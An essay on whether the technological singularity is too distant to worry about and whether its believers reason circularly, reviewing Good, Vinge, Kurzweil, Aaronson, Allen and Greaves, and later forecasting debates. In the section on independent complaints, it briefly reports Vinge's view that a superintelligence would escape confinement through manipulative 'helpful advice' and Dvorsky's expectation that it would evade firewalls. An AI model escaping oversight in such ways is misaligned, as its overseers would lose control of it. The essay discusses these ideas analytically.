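# Is the singularity too distant to worry about, and do its believers argue in a circle?

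## What the singularity claim says, and the two complaints against it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes history so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, such as where it would require dividing by zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. People have applied the word to human affairs since the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change and a coming "singularity" in the history of the species.

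In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk had posted much the same thing a few days earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more cautious in May, saying that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. His complaint is fair, because people have used the term for several different claims.

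Critics have long raised two objections to taking the singularity seriously. The first is that its real prerequisites are so far off that worrying now is a waste of effort. The second is that believers argue in a circle, trusting a final AI to do all the remaining work, much as religious people trust a god.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first full argument for the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good held that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In the paper's most quoted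 line, Good concluded that the first such machine is the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is only about what would happen once the machine exists.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) kept Good's runaway but emphasized what people could know about it. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide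 as the one between humans and other animals, and that people would then have to throw away their models of the future. Science fiction writers had already found that careful extrapolation kept ending in something they could not describe. Vinge allowed for several routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left.

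In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen split Vinge's story into three steps. First, computers reach at least human intelligence, say within a hundred years. Second, they raise their own intelligence rapidly and repeatedly. Third, this changes the world beyond recognition. A reader can accept the first step without accepting the second.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) starts instead from the record of past technology. He argues that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next, and he calls this the "law of accelerating returns". Exponential growth is easy to miss until late. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday, but seven doublings multiply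 the pads 128-fold, and they cover the lake and kill the fish. Kurzweil reckons that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will hold something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (This figure assumes that the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth.) His Singularity is a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, with people merging with their machines and living as long as they like.

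Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity, 2045, on a calculation about hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projects that by the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so one year's new hardware would perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. He does not count that as the Singularity, because he thinks the change in intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He dates it to the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new hardware to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

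It is unclear why the figure should be a billion, since AI Impacts could find no reason why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. A larger gap concerns software. Kurzweil grants that hardware is not sufficient and that the "software of intelligence" matters even more, but he relies on fast progress in scanning and modelling the brain to provide it, and he never compares that progress, in years, with the progress of chips. He has still kept to his date. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor, since exponential growth never reaches infinity.

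### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist in Good's camp, sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that change speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the curves of change are smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

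Vinge's account of the singularity is called the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can be seen from outside. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind. The strong version holds that the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what they will do requires being as smart as they are, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue.

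The Intelligence Explosion is I. J. Good's idea that intelligence produces technology, and if technology then improves intelligence, the two feed each other. The strong claim, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9 others, the series dies out after ten improvements in total, but if each triggers 1.1, it grows until it meets some physical limit.

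The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress would depart from that trend as soon as faster minds took over the research. So an objection that refutes one school may not affect another. Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning that critics tend to invent, in which the Singularity is just "geek religion".

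### What the terms mean

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and propose testing for it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Hassabis requires the ability to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because human thinking is not itself general. Marcus requires a machine as good as the best human, and in the summer of 2026 he counted no more than two passes on a list of ten tasks. In March of that year, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said that AGI was effectively here already. Huang and Marcus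 disagree partly about what machines can do and partly about what counts as AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of it. Some authors ask for more. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone might not produce superintelligence. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at a single human insight even if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life.

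Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), treats it as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. But Shivam and others quote people who describe it as a matter of degree. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided, and in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees "first stirrings". It seems better to think of it in degrees, since the process has several parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip designs and chip manufacturing. The software loop is the fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

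A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The most useful timelines are probability distributions (for example, a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one), because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

### The distance argument

The first complaint has four premises.

1. Superintelligence needs certain prerequisites, things that people must understand or build first.
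2. Those prerequisites are unmet, and they are hard.
3. So superintelligence is far off.
4. What is far off does not warrant present concern.

The conclusion is that superintelligence does not warrant present concern, and the argument does not require superintelligence to be impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) is one of the argument's best-known statements, granted that a singularity is compatible with all known laws of physics.

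Premise 1 is close to a truism. Premise 2 is a factual claim that can go out of date, because a critic has to name what is missing, and engineers may then supply it. Getting from premise 2 to premise 3 requires some way to estimate how many years the difficulties will take to overcome. Premise 4, unlike the others, is a judgment about what to do, and a person can accept the first three and reject it. Marcus comes close to doing so. He thinks superintelligence most likely will not come this decade, but he also warns that without far better work on AI safety, it could escape human control.

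Another problem is that the argument works only if the same distance counts as "far" in both premise 3 and premise 4. Fifteen years might count as far in premise 3, where the rival view is that the singularity has already happened. But it seems much too short for premise 4, given how long people take to prepare for large dangers.

Of the three schools, Accelerating Change is the most vulnerable to the complaint about distance, because it predicts a date. The Intelligence Explosion school describes what would happen if a good enough machine designer existed, and its claim would be just as true or false if that machine took three centuries to build. The same goes for Vinge's horizon, though his predicted window of 2005 to 2030 is open to the complaint.

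### The circularity charge

A circular argument relies, openly or not, on the conclusion it is meant to support. For example, a householder might trust a new plumber because the plumber promised to be honest, and believe the promise because an honest plumber would not lie. Each belief depends on the other, and the householder has no evidence for either.

A causal loop is a process whose output feeds back into it. A small campfire needs a match and some dry kindling to start, but once lit, it dries the damp logs beside it. Those logs catch fire, and their heat dries more logs. Describing this loop is not circular reasoning, because each stage happens after the one that causes it.

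Good's explosion, as he described it, is a loop. The charge is that believers have made a circle out of it:

1. Believers expect a final AI to overcome every remaining obstacle.
2. Their reason for expecting such an AI already assumes that obstacles of that kind have been overcome.
3. So the belief rests on itself, as faith does.

The novelist Ramez Naam comes close to this charge in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. His sharpest criticism is of people who invoke the Singularity as the answer to everything, including illness, climate change and poverty. That is evidence for premise 1 at most, because expecting too much of a machine is a different mistake from assuming the machine in order to prove that it will come. The charge of circularity depends on premise 2, which is a claim about the reasons particular people have given, so a critic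 has to find those reasons in what they wrote.

The charge of circularity most naturally applies to the Intelligence Explosion, where the machines do the later work. Kurzweil's argument for 2045 may be mistaken, but it extrapolates from past data, and a bad extrapolation is not circular. A strict follower of the Event Horizon could not even assert premise 1, because if nobody can predict anything past the horizon, nobody can predict that the machines there will cure ageing.

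### Why the complaints are independent

Naam makes both complaints in one conversation, since he also thinks smarter-than-human AI is "tremendously harder and further away" than enthusiasts believe. But they are separate objections, and a person can accept either without the other. If the case for superintelligence has human researchers meeting each prerequisite in turn, someone could find nothing circular in it and still think superintelligence is three hundred years off. Someone could also hold that every believer argues in a circle and still think superintelligence may arrive next year, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. There are also other ways to be sceptical. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and attacks only the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at a rapidly accelerating rate.

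The circularity charge applies to fearful predictions as well as hopeful ones. Kurzweil predicts that the final AI will end involuntary death. Vinge feared that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and he argued that confinement would fail because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Dvorsky likewise expects a superintelligence to get past firewalls and antivirus software. In both kinds of prediction, a machine that nobody has yet built overcomes every obstacle, whether disease and scarcity or human safeguards. Both kinds of believer therefore need to justify expecting such a machine without first assuming its powers.

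## The argument that easier questions must be answered first

Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008, a week after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, to explain why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the singularity. He agreed with a good deal of the book, including that the harm of suffering outweighs any wisdom it brings, that there is nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature, and that machines would deserve rights if they argued for them with enough originality and wit. But he did not share the optimism of Kurzweil, who saw exponential progress nearly everywhere. Aaronson saw a few fragile victories in a world that was using up its resources and where progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed.

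### Aaronson's five reasons

Aaronson's first reason, which he called the most important, comes from his own field. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a large sudoku. Whether the two classes are the same is one of the great questions of mathematics, but Aaronson did not spend his life on it, because there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody could answer either. One was whether P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, so a proof that P differs from NP would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, but in 2008 nobody could prove even the second claim.

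After years of this, when Aaronson hears a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?", he habitually asks which easier question people would probably have to answer anyway. If someone presses him to estimate how long the original question will take to answer, he hedges. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of their predecessors couldn't usefully estimate how far away the proofs were.

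His second reason is that a distant goal may turn out to be the wrong goal. He couldn't say what discovery might make people laugh at the idea of uploading their brains to computers, but the further off the goal is, the more time there is for such a discovery. He asked whether anybody before 1950 had written a forecast of the twenty-first century that did not now seem mostly quaint. A reader suggested an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand, with air travel for all, a federated Europe and women in many of the highest offices. His third reason is that other clever people were already thinking about the singularity, so he had less need to.

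The fourth is the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity had billions of years ahead, with vastly more people than have lived so far, anyone alive today would be improbably early. So the end is probably nearer than optimists suppose. Aaronson had read the rebuttals and the replies to them, and kept the argument only as a check on optimism.

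The fifth reason is his own experience of AI. At the age of 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the user's question. At Cornell he programmed robot footballers and learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", but retracted this in 2023. Even in 2008 he allowed for "black swans", unforeseen events that would change the question, and told a commenter that it was far from safe to assume there would be none.

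Only some of this bears on how far off superintelligence is. The Doomsday Argument, if it works, counts against a long and populous future, so it is consistent with a superintelligence wiping out humanity in ten years. Michael Vassar, in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, noticed that the second and fifth reasons come close to contradicting each other. If people usually revise distant goals before reaching them, we shouldn't expect them to pursue the same goal for millennia, and Vassar could think of essentially no goal that people had reached that way.

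Aaronson also disputed Vinge's claim that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. If the same is true of minds, a superintelligence would be much faster than a person, but people could still follow its history in extreme slow motion. Another commenter, Anna Salamon, objected that a human can simulate any computer only with the help of something like pen and paper, and that a trainer could probably condition mice to do the same with a suitable recording device. If mice also pass the threshold, passing it does not show that humans could follow a superintelligence's thinking.

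### Must the easier question come first?

The case therefore depends mostly on the argument about prerequisites, and P versus NP is an unusually tidy example of it. Any proof that P differs from NP also proves that P differs from PSPACE. No theorem similarly connects building human-level AI with understanding thought. Aaronson wrote only that people would "probably" have to answer the easier question.

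Even in mathematics, the easier question does not have to be answered first. A direct proof that P differs from NP would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. The PSPACE question is still open, which is good evidence that P versus NP is hard, but mathematicians don't have to settle it before they work on P versus NP.

The order is even looser in engineering. People built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics that explain them. Evolution is a more extreme case, since it produced the human brain with no understanding at all. But that took billions of years, so although it shows that intelligence can arise without a theory of intelligence, it doesn't show that engineers could build it without one in a practical amount of time.

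### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Aaronson never specified which question had to come first. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves did three years later in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *Technology Review*. They pointed out that faster hardware only runs today's software faster, and that a singularity by 2045 would also require much more capable software. They held that nobody could write such software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

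They expected that understanding to come slowly, because science advances irregularly, with flashes of insight between long stretches of laboratory work, and major breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them. They gave nuclear fusion and cancer research as examples. They also argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories for each new advance, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain shows more variation the more closely researchers look, so it gets harder to understand as they learn more.

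Existing programs seemed to support them. An excellent chess program could not apply its skill to any other game. A medical program containing very detailed information about the human body could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' premise-by-premise reconstruction of the argument, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. In this argument, the first is too slow because of the brake, and the second fails because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the scanned parts behave. The third way, AI research, appeared to be far from the goal and not improving exponentially.

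This argument is better than one about brain science alone because it tries to rule out every route to the singularity. But AI Impacts found too little support in it to judge whether progress would be too slow. Allen and Greaves called the progress slow and the distance long but measured neither. Even slow progress over a long distance could reach the singularity by a given date, depending on the actual speed and distance.

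### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed, because Allen's article cited only an essay from 2001. The blogger Al Fin quoted both sides at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil answered that single technology projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth, just as each molecule in a gas moves unpredictably while the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. He also accused Allen of confusing one technology with the longer trend. He gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could shrink them no further. The pressure to find a replacement grew as that limit approached.

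Both answers have some force for hardware, which has improved steadily for a long time. But the analogy with air is weak, because a litre of air has such stable averages only by holding more than 10²² molecules, and the world has far fewer technology projects. Neither answer addresses software, which was the point at issue.

Kurzweil's argument about the brain was more relevant. The brain's design comes from the genome, which he estimated contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing each with one byte would take about two million times as much information as a 50-million-byte design. So the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, and Kurzweil estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms.

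If that is right, it limits how long the recipe for a brain can be, but not how long people might take to find it. A safe's combination may have only six digits, but a burglar who tries one combination every ten seconds could need nearly four months to open the safe.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted scientists to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to borrow the methods. So he accepted much of Allen and Greaves's prerequisite, and disagreed mainly about how long it would take to meet. Al Fin thought Allen had the more realistic view, and suspected Kurzweil of reasoning that hard problems will always be solved because others have been solved before. But Kurzweil challenged the prerequisite itself, and so did more damage to the argument, when he remarked almost in passing that much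 of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

### How AI went round the science of the mind

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, challenged this argument directly, saying that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had a fair answer, since a photograph of a circuit board shows where the components are but not what each one does.

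Kurzweil described a better way around this problem in *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge. He wrote that reverse engineering the brain was not the only route to strong AI. His own work on pattern recognition used "self-organizing methods" such as neural networks, which can produce subtle behaviour without equally complex software.

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training program shows the network an example, measures how wrong its output is, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down the rules that the network follows. Engineers know every detail of the training procedure, but they have no complete theory of why it works so well and can explain only part of what goes on inside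 the finished network.

Today's language models, which developers train in this way, can easily infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. The same models can discuss a medical case, explain a chess opening and write a computer program. Developers built them while the science of human cognition was far from complete. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about how slowly brain science moves, but they were wrong to suppose that developers had to wait for it before they could build general-purpose software.

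A defender of the argument can reply that these systems still fall short of human-level AI, and that the remaining progress will require the missing science. That could be true, but it is a new claim, and the defender has to say which ability is missing and why only a theory of cognition could supply it.

### From "unsolved" to "far off"

Even if some prerequisite is necessary and nobody knows how to meet it, it doesn't follow that meeting it will take long. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, telling Aaronson that he was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty".

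Yudkowsky compared building AI with building a star out of hydrogen. Physicists know what building a star takes, so they can be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut. Nobody understands AI that well. It will feel very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and people can easily mistake that feeling for information about when it will arrive. According to Yudkowsky, heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still did when they were five years away.

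Aaronson replied that he had claimed no such knowledge and had only guessed at probabilities. He also doubted the history, because he thought physicists in the 1930s had soon understood that a bomb was feasible, but only by turning a whole country into a uranium factory, as Niels Bohr put it. In his view, they had only failed to foresee the war that led a country to do so. He doubted that AI had a "key" at all, and likened it to cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors to rooms with more little keys.

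Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth about the history of atomic energy. Vassar, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, pointed out that as late as 1939 most physicists believed nuclear chain reactions were impossible, and that Enrico Fermi was among those who resisted the idea. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. But two famous surprises can't show how often a problem that looks hard turns out to be nearly solved. Fusion power is an example of the opposite. By 2011, when Allen and Greaves mentioned it, researchers had worked on it for some sixty years without producing a power station.

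Yudkowsky's argument also counts against confidence that AI is near. He claimed that people have "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other", which undermines a firm forecast of ten years as much as one of ten centuries.

Deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) has turned out to be more like a master key than Aaronson expected. The same basic method has worked for recognising images, translating languages, playing games and writing code. But developers have needed many smaller tricks to make it work, so his picture was partly right.

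William Newman, another of Aaronson's readers, estimated the delay. Newman judged from the genes that lay out a baby's brain that a system able to learn like a baby might be no more complicated to design than the operating system Unix, which also took several good ideas and plenty of tedious work. Newman claimed that in such cases the design usually arrives within about ten years of affordable hardware. Newman thought hardware on the scale of the brain might be available by about 2018, which would put the design around 2028. Newman listed some exceptions to this rule, including a result about the stability of orbits that took mathematicians centuries. The estimate also depends on whether the comparison with Unix is sound.

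Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses a current version of the argument. Many sceptics now say that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can never become AGI, and that AGI is too far off to worry about because it requires a new paradigm. Alexander grants the need for a new paradigm and asks how long we should expect to wait for one.

His answer uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* more years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The wait therefore has a 50% chance of being shorter than *a* years and a 25% chance of being shorter than *a*/3 years. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old in 2026, so another breakthrough of that size has a 50%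 chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. For one as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects companies to exploit a new paradigm quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and they now have the computers.

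All this depends on the next breakthrough being the one that AGI requires, and Lindy's Law can't show that. It uses no information about AI beyond a date, so it would produce the same estimate for a field that had run out of ideas. Still, it is enough to refute the inference Alexander is attacking, that if LLMs are a dead end, we can rule out AGI in the next five years.

### Several routes to the same place

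In *Aaronson on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) agreed with Aaronson that hand-coded AI was very hard and far off, and that its arrival need not end poverty, despotism or death. But Hanson was concerned about a different route, whole brain emulation, in which someone scans a brain in fine detail and runs a model of it on a computer. He thought this likely "within a half century or so", or by about 2058, and wanted policymakers to take account of it so that it would not surprise them.

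Emulation doesn't require a general theory of intelligence, so Aaronson's main reason doesn't show that emulation is far off. But it has its own prerequisites. Aaronson told his commenters that the physicist Richard Jones had impressed him with the argument that tiny machines for scanning the brain from inside would have to work in the warm, wet conditions of the body, and that their designers would end up reinventing molecular biology. Imaging frozen slices of brain may avoid that problem. A commenter called KaoriBlue thought that researchers would soon be able to do this in enough detail to roughly reconstruct the circuits of the visual cortex.

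Hanson was right to look beyond hand-coded AI, but the important alternative so far has been a third route, which has advanced further since 2008 than either hand-coded AI or brain emulation.

Suppose a forecaster lists four steps to superintelligence. Each takes 15 years and can't begin until the one before it is finished, so the goal is 60 years off. But if there is a 20-year route the forecaster hasn't thought of, the goal is only 20 years off, even if all four estimates are correct. It would still be 20 years off if one of the four steps were proved impossible.

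If there is only a 30% chance that the quicker route exists, the most likely wait is still 60 years, and the average is 48 (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60). But giving only the figure of 60 leaves out the 30% chance of superintelligence in 20 years.

A bypass helps only if it avoids the slow steps. If every possible route requires some component that takes 50 years to develop, superintelligence is at least 50 years away. To make the argument from prerequisites work, a critic has to show that every route, including those nobody has described yet, requires the missing component. That is very hard to show. Allen and Greaves named three routes, and today's AI came from the one they expected to fail for lack of a theory.

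Nobody should assume that an unknown shortcut exists, either. Steven Byrnes, who argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that a much more powerful kind of AI may remain to be discovered, concedes that when a technology promises enormous profits, people seldom make a sudden breakthrough that they could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Forecasters also overlook obstacles as well as shortcuts, which is Aaronson's point about doors with more doors behind them.

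In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests picturing several specific possibilities instead of one. He warns that the benefits are mixed, because picturing anything in detail can bias a person's judgment.

### Multiplying doubts and adding up hopes

Forecasters can also go wrong by attaching probabilities to the steps. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the chance of getting through all six is 1 in 64, or under 2%. Trump had passed four of the stages when Yudkowsky discussed the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. By Silver's method, his chance of winning the nomination was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

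The mistake, Yudkowsky argued, lies in treating each stage as though the earlier ones carried no information. The correct formula for four stages is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chance of surviving the fifth should go up. The same is true of research. Suppose superintelligence requires ten advances, and each looks 80% likely when considered alone. Multiplying the ten figures gives about 11%. But if researchers make the first advance, their methods are probably good, and the second becomes more likely. If the first has an 80% chance, and each of the others has a 97% chance once those before it have happened, the chance of all ten is about 61%.

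Neither Aaronson nor Allen and Greaves multiplied probabilities like this, but a long list of unsolved problems can have the same effect on a reader. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, someone who looks hard enough can divide almost anything into stages and make it seem unlikely. The error is worse if some of the stages are optional. Allen and Greaves's list included a science of cognition, for example, but developers built language models without one.

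*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that optimists can make the opposite mistake. They list many ways something could happen, slightly overestimate the chance of each, and add the chances up. Five routes to superintelligence with a 20% chance each add up to 100%, which makes it seem certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), or 41% if each has only a 10% chance. If all five depend on the same missing discovery, the figure could be little higher than the chance for a single route.

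## The missing abilities that sceptics named, and what became of them

Scott Aaronson never specified which question about AI had to be answered first, and Allen and Greaves picked one that developers bypassed. Other sceptics listed particular abilities that machines lacked, and some added dates, so we can check the second premise of the distance argument item by item.

### What the sceptics put on record

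In early 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four "canaries" for human-level AI in an article for *MIT Technology Review*. The term comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because the birds collapsed from bad air before people did. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints the full article with a rebuttal between the paragraphs.

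Etzioni's first canary was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager learning to drive signs up for lessons, decides to work on parallel parking, notices that the angle was wrong and remembers what the instructor said about the mirrors. Etzioni held that machines did none of this and only did the statistics at the end. His other three canaries were cars that drive as well as people, AI that can do a doctor's whole job instead of only reading scans, and AI that can hold a substantial conversation. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He found it hard to believe that a machine that couldn't work out what "it" meant was about to take over the world. He thought machines were decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old, and he discounted their victories at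 Go because people had done most of the work of framing the problem.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed overconfidence about AI on four fallacies. The first is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. The second is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines. The third is to name programs and tests after human abilities, so that a high score on a "reading comprehension" test sounds like comprehension when the program may only have found a statistical shortcut. The fourth is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body or emotions. Mitchell thought that machines lacked common sense above all, including an infant's basic knowledge of space, time and cause, and the ability to form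 abstractions and draw analogies.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, went further and gave dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions, most of the form "no earlier than" some year, and promised to score them every January until 2050. He expected dexterous robot hands and an AI with ongoing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does would not come before 2050.

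Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal simulation that lets a machine predict the results of its possible actions and choose between them. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design centred on one. The same year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no system trained on text alone, not even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

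Gary Marcus's main complaint has been about reliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that deep learning works best where a rough answer will do, and that trustworthy reasoning also needs explicit symbols and rules. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots would be "all demo and very little product".

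### Conversation and common sense

Conversation was the first of these abilities that AI gained. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than three years after Etzioni's article, and current chatbots solve the trophy puzzle easily. Language models were already improving at such puzzles before he wrote. A commenter on the *Response to Oren Etzioni* noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score by a language model on puzzles of this kind from 63% to 71%, when people scored about 92%.

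Chatbots trained on text were soon answering LeCun's question about the table correctly too. This shows that he had underestimated how much people have written down about the physical world. It doesn't prove that the chatbots have a world model in his sense, since a system could answer the question correctly and still be useless at planning a route through a cluttered kitchen.

The argument about world models has since become hard to follow because everyone who uses the term means something different by it, as Brooks (2026) complains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He is particularly scornful of companies that want AI agents to learn a world model by playing video games. He argues that programmers have already written a world model into the game by hand, so anyone who wants it could read the source code and save tens of millions of dollars.

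Mitchell expected machines to need an infant's core knowledge, and thought that studying young children was a promising way to learn how to provide it. Developers mostly skipped that step. They trained models to predict the next word of a text, which sounds like a very narrow task, and the models became able to discuss nearly anything. Either the models picked up the core knowledge in a way nobody planned, or they can manage without it. Either way, Mitchell's first fallacy was less of a fallacy than it looked in 2021, because improvement at a narrow task did lead to something general in this case.

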